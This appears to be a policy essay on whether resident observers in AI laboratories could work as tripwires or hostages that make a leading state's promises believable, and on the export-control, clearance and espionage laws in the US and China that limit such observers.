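Nobody had attacked the troops in these scenarios. The experiments in Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) included attacks, but support for escalation rose only modestly, and more from a desire for revenge than from concern about America's reputation. Their 2023 article, *The tripwire effect*, concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

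Reading about hypothetical deaths is very different from watching real funerals while a president calls for action. Slack's dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) argues, by contrast, that nationalism would compel a government to respond even if the force was small. Evidence from real deaths does not settle the matter. *Losing on the Home Front* (Vanden Eynde, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) used 26,776 survey responses from nine countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that battlefield deaths increased demand for withdrawal. But those countries were already fighting, and deaths may have a different effect at the start of a war.

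### What reassures allies

A tripwire also has to convince the people it protects. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about four kinds of American support: tripwires, forces large enough to fight, temporary shows of strength, and ships or aircraft offshore. Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* reports that the experts felt safest with forces that could fight. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's earlier essay, *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018), suggested that allies might expect Washington to pull out a token force in a crisis, or to do nothing if its soldiers died.

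Mastro doubts that these findings apply in Asia. She also argues that a force acts as a tripwire because of the risk it faces, not its size, and that its strength depends on the enemy. Her point about risk counts against using AI observers as a tripwire, because they would be in almost no danger.

Some allied leaders have more faith in small forces. Malksoo (2024) quotes the Polish foreign minister Radek Sikorski as saying that countries with American soldiers on their territory do not get invaded. South Korea in 1950 is an exception.

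### How a hostage makes a promise believable

With a hostage, by contrast, the side making the promise places something it values in the other side's power. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described exchanging hostages as an ancient way to secure agreements that no court could enforce. He added that the ancients also exchanged spies deliberately, so that each side would get information it could believe. Resident observers would do much the same job as those spies.

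The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may refuse to build a specialised factory for one customer for fear the customer will cancel. If the customer puts up something it would lose by cancelling, the supplier can safely build. But the supplier might then invent a reason to keep what it holds. Williamson therefore advised a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

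The earlier worked example shows why both valuations matter. If the leader breaks its promise of an even split a year later, it can cut the follower's share from 500 to 90 and gain 410. A hostage worth more than 410 to the leader would remove the temptation, as long as the leader was certain to lose it by breaking the promise. But if the hostage is also worth more than 410 to the follower, the follower does better by seizing it and letting the bargain collapse, because it then has the hostage plus 90 instead of 500. A good hostage must therefore be worth more than 410 to the leader and less than 410 to the follower. Gold fails this test because it is worth about the same to both.

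The leader must also believe that the follower would carry out the threat. If the leader thinks the chance of this is only 50%, the hostage has to be worth 820 to it.

Francis I of France took this gamble with his own children. The emperor Charles V had captured him in battle in 1525, and in January 1526 Francis promised to give up Burgundy in return for his freedom. That March his two eldest sons, aged eight and six, took his place as prisoners. Once home, Francis said he had made the promise under duress, kept Burgundy and joined an alliance against Charles. Charles held the boys for more than four years, in increasingly harsh conditions, but did not kill them. In 1529 he agreed to a ransom of two million gold crowns and left Burgundy in French hands for the time being.

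The princes were precious to their father and of little direct use to Charles, so they were good hostages by Williamson's standard. Charles still got only money for them, because he was unwilling to harm them. A threat to destroy property would be easier to believe.

### Observers who can go home

AI observers do not meet the first requirement for a tripwire, because the host can get what it wants without hurting them. It can cancel their passes and put them on a plane. An expulsion without injuries would give the public in the observers' home countries little reason to demand retaliation.

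If its observers were expelled, the sending government would care mostly about no longer being able to see into the laboratory. Its citizens might not understand why a few cancelled passes mattered. *Extended Deterrence Dilemmas in the Grey Zone* used survey experiments and crisis simulations and found considerable reluctance to use military means against even a limited Russian incursion into the Baltics, and few people would be more willing to fight over observers' access to a laboratory.

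The response would also be easy to withhold. Officials could call the expulsion a misunderstanding and ask for talks, as governments often did when nuclear inspectors were expelled. A leading state planning a breakout would hope the talks lasted until it had the new capability, much as Stalin hoped to win in Korea before the Americans could organise themselves.

Reiter and Poast's solution is a force large enough to slow the attacker. Observers in an AI laboratory might slow the host if they controlled a lock on its chips, though simply sending more observers would not. For example, the largest clusters of chips could stop working unless observers from both countries renewed a code every week. The host's engineers would eventually get around the lock, but if that took them a month, the follower would have a month to act. Engineers would first have to build a lock that the host could not secretly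 defeat in advance, and the leader would have to trust the follower not to stop the leader's research without cause.

### Who is hostage to whom

Observers sent by the follower live under the leader's control, so if they serve as hostages, they restrain the follower. China might hesitate to sabotage the power supply of an American data centre with Chinese officials inside. If it recalled them first, their departure would warn the Americans. A one-sided arrangement could therefore give the leader a little protection and some warning of an attack, without giving it any reason to keep its promise.

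The effect is much more balanced if both states send observers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to Votkinsk and Utah. But the leader in AI has less to learn from the follower's laboratories than the follower has to learn from the leader's, so losing that access would be a light punishment for the leader.

To bind itself more firmly, the leader would have to put something of its own at risk.

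| Possible hostage | What the leader would lose | What the follower would gain by keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or gold | Its full value | Its full value |
| Model weights | Its exclusive use of the model | A working copy of the model |
| Senior engineers living abroad | Some of its best staff | People who know the leader's methods |
| A data centre the follower can destroy but not use | Its computing power | Nothing |

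Model weights are the worst choice of hostage, because handing them over gives the follower the model before anyone has broken a promise. Engineers are little better, since the follower could question them. A democracy also could not decently agree to let a rival imprison its citizens for a decision they had not made. Francis's example shows that the threat might not work anyway.

The data centre fits Williamson's description best. It could be located in a third country, within the follower's reach, and use chips that stop working unless their owner keeps renewing a licence. The follower could destroy it but would gain no computing power by capturing it. The exposed computers in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would serve a similar purpose.

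The main difficulty is finding a hostage valuable enough. In the worked example, it has to be worth 41% of everything in dispute. A government that thought AI would give it lasting dominance over its rivals might accept losing even its largest data centre. The threat of that loss could still deter a breach that promised only a few months' advantage.

### Making the response automatic

Another way to bind the leader is to make the follower's response almost certain. A moderate penalty that is almost certain is more useful than a severe one that the leader doubts the follower will impose. If a breach is worth 410 to the leader, a penalty that the follower is sure to impose needs to be only slightly larger than that. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the follower will act, the penalty has to exceed 4,100.

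The follower could first promise publicly to respond, so that its leaders would be embarrassed if they did nothing. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, in which Americans disapproved more of a president who failed to carry out a threat if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. But Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare the support a leader would lose by backing down with the support lost by going to war. If going to war would lose more support, a public threat may not be believable. A promise to cut off exports is easier to keep, and voters may be less forgiving if the government breaks it.

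A stronger method is to make the penalty automatic unless somebody acts to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. If one of the parties declared that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which normally blocks sanctions, would therefore let them return. Britain, France and Germany started the process on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and inspectors still could not visit the bombed nuclear sites more than a year afterwards. The procedure restored the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but it could not make those two countries enforce them or make Iran reopen the sites.

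An AI agreement could use licences that expire. The follower might sell the leader rare-earth metals under monthly permits, each valid only if the observers had confirmed that they still had full access. If the leader expelled the observers, no new permit would take effect, so the follower's officials would not need to agree on a punishment. The leader could also put money in escrow with a neutral country and lose that money if it expelled the observers.

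The follower should not receive that money. If it did, it could profit by sending rude observers to provoke the host into expelling them, or by recalling its observers and claiming that the host had forced them out. The neutral country could give the money to an unrelated cause instead.

### False alarms and escalation

The more automatic a penalty is, the more damage a mistake can do. Suppose that a trigger based on lost contact with the observers gives a false alarm in 1% of months. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. If the trigger also required a second, independent sign with the same error rate, such as high electricity use at a site that should be shut down, the chance would fall to about 1%. But the trigger would also miss more real breaches. If each sign appears in 90% of them, both appear in only 81%. A cyberattack on the monitoring network might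 also produce both signs, perhaps on behalf of a third country that wanted the agreement to fail.

A schedule of penalties would give the two governments time to correct an error. The host might have one day to explain the loss of access and offer a substitute check. Permits could lapse after three days, and the host could forfeit its escrow after two weeks. These steps would fit within the seven weeks in which a warning was useful in the worked example. The penalties should stop at any stage if the observers return, because a host that has already incurred every penalty has no reason to let them back in.

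The schedule should exclude sabotage and military attack. Reiter's history suggests that governments would refuse to make war automatic anyway, and a follower would be especially foolish to commit in advance to fighting a stronger state over what might be a broken network cable. Preparing such an attack is also dangerous. Clingendael's *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026) warns that NATO's visible forces in the Baltic states may strengthen Russia's incentive to strike first. Similarly, if the leader found malware that the follower had planted in its power grid in preparation, it might immediately remove the malware, expel the observers and speed up its research. An expiring permit leaves the leader nothing to strike first, although the leader could stockpile the metals before breaking its promise.

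## The security rules that keep foreign staff out of AI laboratories

Penalties for expelling observers matter only if the host's laws let the observers in. Under American law, an engineer in California who explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China, even if the colleague never leaves the United States. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

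### How the deemed export rule works

An employer must first determine whether the information is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* define technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the Commerce Department keeps a list of the sensitive kinds. Most other commercial information belongs to a leftover category, EAR99, and seldom requires a licence. The rules do not cover published information, or research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The total research transparency proposed by the AI Futures Project would remove much of the legal problem, because a company can show a published method to anyone.

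The employer then asks whether there will be a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines the term to include conversations, documents and any inspection that reveals technology or source code. A visitor who reads controlled code on an engineer's screen has received an export, while one who only walks past a row of servers probably has not. The bureau justifies the rule in its FAQs by arguing that there is no more effective way to disclose know-how than to "work side-by-side in a laboratory", which is roughly what a resident observer would do.

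The technology is treated as having gone to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer who becomes Canadian, for example, counts as Canadian. The separate rules for weapons technology are stricter because they count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

American citizens, green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum are exempt. Giving observers diplomatic status would not by itself let a company show them controlled technology, because diplomats are not exempt.

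If a licence is necessary, the employer submits a separate application for each person. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the application includes a passport, a visa, a CV with every gap explained, and a plan for keeping controlled technology from unauthorised people. The employer normally reports on the person's status every year. The bureau's policy is to approve an application unless there is an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users.

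That test makes sense for an employee, who is supposed to keep the technology inside the company. An observer's job is to report to a foreign government, so the bureau would have to decide in advance what the observer could report. A team of 30, like the one at Votkinsk, would need up to 30 applications, and every replacement might need another.

The observer's employer matters too. If someone is on leave from a foreign organisation on the Entity List, an American blacklist, the bureau treats releasing technology to that person as releasing it to the organisation. The release then requires a licence, even if the person's country could otherwise receive the technology freely. The academy that designs China's nuclear weapons has been on the list since 1997. Its scientists would be natural candidates for an inspection team, since some of them discussed verification with American laboratories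 in the 1990s.

### What the rule covers for AI

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights were publicly available, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. GAO says companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it.

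A replacement took much longer. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19. The new rule mainly concerns chips and overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

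For a Chinese citizen without a green card, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| What the person would learn | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| Published research | No |
| Unpublished training methods and code | Usually not, unless the person works for a blacklisted organisation |
| Semiconductor technology on the control list | Often |
| Weapons data, for example in a model's answer | Yes, and the policy is to refuse |
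| Model weights | There is no special category, but the government can demand a licence by letter |

The export rules do little to protect the algorithmic secrets that worry a leading company most. The law would usually allow a company to explain an unlisted training method to a Chinese employee. Companies keep such methods secret mainly through contracts, trade-secret law and locked doors.

The US government can bar an AI company's foreign staff from its models at short notice. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos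 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the order probably rested on a 2018 law that lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Commerce often sends such letters to chip exporters, but they usually name particular customers.

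The reason for the order was unclear at first. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem it considered minor. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, referred to possible misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

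If Chinese observers had been working at Anthropic that month, the letter would have cut them off from its two most important models without anyone expelling them. Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington was worried about hackers or was hiding something. An agreement would need to exempt observers from such letters, or at least treat any such letter as a loss of access.

### Who can get a security clearance

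The rules for classified information are much stricter. Under an executive order from 1995, only American citizens can hold an ordinary security clearance, so a green card, which exempts an engineer from the deemed export rule, is not enough. Immigrants become eligible when they naturalise, though investigators look closely at their relatives and property abroad.

The one exception is a "limited access authorization", which an agency can give to a foreigner with rare expertise for a particular project. The person can see nothing classified above Secret, and nothing that the United States would not release to the person's own government. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A Chinese official would meet almost none of these conditions, because the United States shares very little classified information with China and could not send investigators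 there to check the official's past.

Under the current executive order, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that others produce for it. To classify a private company's frontier AI research, it would have to bring the work under a government contract, take over the laboratory, or persuade Congress to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

Any of these would disrupt the companies badly. Researchers with foreign passports would have to leave the classified work, even those with green cards, who normally wait five years before they can apply for citizenship. Their American colleagues would have to pass investigations that can take many months. The companies would also have to limit the influence of foreign investors.

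If the laboratories' work were classified, foreign observers would probably be among the first people removed, whether or not the government was planning a breakout. The president could still authorise disclosures to a rival, as earlier presidents did when they gave Moscow missile data under arms treaties. Unless the president did so, classification would effectively expel the observers without anyone having to announce it, so the two governments should agree beforehand to treat it as an expulsion.

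### Closing the national laboratories

A state-run AI project might be in a national laboratory, where foreigners already face tighter limits than in a private company. The Senate Intelligence Committee said that about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to these laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The figure covers a wide range of unclassified work, so it does not show how many saw anything sensitive.

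Since April 2025, US law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, unless the government grants a waiver. In September 2025, NASA barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its facilities and networks.

New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that eleven senators asked the energy secretary in January to ban Chinese citizens from all the national laboratories. The Energy Department was then running the Genesis Mission, a large AI programme that officials have compared to the Manhattan Project. The senators argued that vetting cannot work because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. Two senior Republican senators pressed the administration again in June, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate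 scrutiny* (2026).

An inspection agreement would mean asking these senators to accept people who came specifically to report to Beijing. They might find this slightly easier than it sounds, because everyone would know whom an official observer worked for. But a host could avoid observers by moving its most important AI work from a company into a weapons laboratory, where the law already excludes them.

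### How much AI companies depend on foreign researchers

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of their researchers are Chinese citizens. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's article on vetting. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top American AI start-ups.

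Just Security also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. This measure is useful because anyone can check where a researcher studied. It does not show citizenship, however, since someone who graduated in Beijing in 2010 may now be an American.

Other claims have no clear method. In July 2025 the investor Deedy Das posted a list of 44 people on Meta's new superintelligence team, which he attributed to an anonymous employee, and said half of them were from China. He did not explain whether he meant their citizenship, birthplace or education, a distinction that is crucial for the deemed export rule.

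Dependence on foreign talent makes a broad ban unattractive. In 2026 administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. Companies objected, and that June's executive order did not include the proposal. Instead, the president issued a memorandum telling security agencies to offer AI companies help, including with vetting their staff.

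Government help would solve a legal problem for the companies. Many of them are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Following these rules could reveal the investigators' findings to a suspected spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. It also suggests reserving the strictest checks for the few people who can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards.

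The companies have tightened security themselves. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where the superintelligence team works.

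One arrest has made these precautions look more reasonable. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a listening device in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. Nine days later, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He is charged with trying to intercept conversations, not with working for a foreign state, and had not entered a plea by mid-October. OpenAI has found no sign that he took model weights or source code.

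### The case for keeping observers out

Security officials have good reasons to oppose resident observers. A rival government would choose its own observers, and its intelligence service would have a strong motive to place officers among them. An honest engineer might be little safer, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told a House committee in July 2026 that American agencies had already fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology.

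Guards can stop an observer from carrying out a disk, but not from remembering a training method, which may come down to one idea and a few numbers. Nuclear secrets presented the same problem, as Klaus Fuchs showed at Los Alamos. But a country that learned how a bomb worked still had to spend years producing plutonium, while a rival AI company could try a new method the next day on chips it already owned.

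An observer could also help to recruit spies without breaking a rule. After a few months in an office, most people know who is in debt, who missed a promotion and who thinks the company is reckless. The observer would only have to pass on the names, and an intelligence officer could approach those people elsewhere. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees after they had joined.

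Similar knowledge would help a saboteur. An observer might learn which cooling pump has no backup, when the guards change shifts, or which engineer can alter the training data without a second signature. Even if inspectors had read-only access, as in Choussat and Khoja's plan, a saboteur could use what the inspectors had read.

Finally, an AI laboratory could produce secrets that matter to the state as well as to the company. If a company testing an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, it would probably tell its own government first and keep the method secret.

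A resident observer would want to watch the testing of unreleased models. If testing revealed a cryptographic weakness, a Chinese inspector under whole-lab inspection could read about it in internal messages, perhaps before any American official knew. Until organisations switched to stronger cryptography, a government that knew the details might be able to attack systems that others still considered safe.

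An inspector would learn nothing from a discovery like this about whether the company was obeying an AI agreement, so it is the worst case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The host also could not keep both its promise to open its records to a rival and its obvious duty to withhold this one.

### Replies to the security case

Supporters of inspection can reply that a great deal already leaks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its companies extracted from American models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets about AI hardware to benefit China while he was an ordinary engineer at Google.

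This reply is only partly convincing. Training an imitation on a released model's answers does not reveal how the developers trained the original, and outsiders cannot imitate an unreleased model. A leading laboratory's most valuable secrets are about its future work. But a secret such as a weakness in cryptography might not last long. If Chinese models are only some months behind, Chinese researchers could find the same weakness themselves.

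The host also learns from the observers' questions. A question about a project that the company has never announced reveals that the foreign government already has a source, and other questions show what that government considers important and what it has not yet understood. Counter-intelligence officers would know where a declared observer worked and lived, whereas Anthropic's filing describes people who apply for jobs under false identities. If the two countries exchanged observers, Americans in Chinese laboratories would have the same opportunities.

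The most practical solution is to limit what observers can see. They could check electricity use and chip records, and read code only when they found a discrepancy. Just Security recommends keeping certain foreign employees away from tests designed to elicit weapons information, and a company could likewise keep observers away from cryptography research.

A host could then hide a forbidden project by calling it cryptography. A limit on computing power would help. If closed projects could use no more than 2% of a site's chips, enforced by meters outside the closed area, a training run that would take the whole site 30 days would take them 1,500 days, or more than four years. A small team could still discover a better training method there, but it would have to use the method where observers could see it or at an undeclared site.

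Narrow access would not satisfy a follower that feared a breakthrough in methods more than a large training run. But the security services could accept it, and it seems a better place to start than asking for full access.

### What American observers would face in China

Reciprocal inspection would send Americans to Chinese companies, where the legal dangers are greater. In July 2023 China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents, data and other materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define precisely. Officers can inspect a suspect's electronic devices, and the authorities can bar them from leaving the country.

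China's revised law on state secrets took effect in May 2024. State secrets can include scientific and technological information, and the revision added a looser category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An American observer might ask for a routine training log and learn only afterwards that an official considered it secret. The Chinese employee who handed it over would be in worse trouble, since supplying state secrets to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment or, in the most serious cases, death.

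These laws have already obstructed inspections that China wanted. Chinese factories need certificates of good manufacturing practice to sell medicines in the European Union, and European officials inspect the factories in person. After the 2023 revision, some German drug inspectors reportedly refused to go because they feared arrest for spying. An AI observer would have more reason to fear arrest, because the job would involve reading a company's code for months rather than visiting a drug factory for a few days.

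Their fear was understandable. In March 2023 China had detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas, and a Beijing court later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. If a few such cases are enough to frighten inspectors away, a host government can keep foreign observers out of its laboratories without expelling anyone. It could keep its own observers abroad and blame the other government for not filling its posts in the host's laboratories.

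### The laws a treaty would have to change

A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, but either route would probably require a new law. That law would have to replace individual export licences with a general exemption for named observers, and specify what they could see and who they could report it to. Export rules already contain a similar exception for items that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors use in their official work.

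The law would also have to cover accidental disclosures, such as a model producing controlled weapons data while an observer was watching. Without protection, the company could be liable for an illegal export, and its lawyers would probably tell staff to keep observers away from every screen. Congress would also have to change visa law, which bars people who enter the country to evade controls on technology.

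China would need equivalent exceptions to its laws on espionage, state secrets and data. Its Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Its export-control law also covers Chinese citizens who supply controlled items to foreigners, so an engineer in Beijing could break it by answering an American's question. The simplest solution would be for the security ministries to approve, before the first observer arrived, a list of records that employees could always hand over. Chinese leaders could get such changes through the legislature, and later reverse them, more easily than an American president could.

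In both countries, employees would need protection as much as the observers. An engineer who truthfully answered an observer's question should not be prosecuted or fired for it. Otherwise, employees would be safest saying nothing, and observers could not tell whether they were afraid or hiding wrongdoing.

The observers would need immunity. The INF Treaty gave inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have, so the host could not arrest them, and chemical weapons inspectors have similar rights. Immunity would also protect an observer who really was a spy, since the host could expel the observer but not put them on trial. To keep such an expulsion from looking like the start of a breakout, the host could show its evidence to a neutral third party, and the other government could send a replacement within days.

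A treaty would have to protect former observers permanently for what they saw and reported on the job. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave and working for a research organisation, and held him for almost three years. Canada's prime minister argued that China was ignoring Kovrig's diplomatic immunity, and China replied that he had none. An observer who spent two years in a Chinese laboratory and later returned for a conference could face the same argument.
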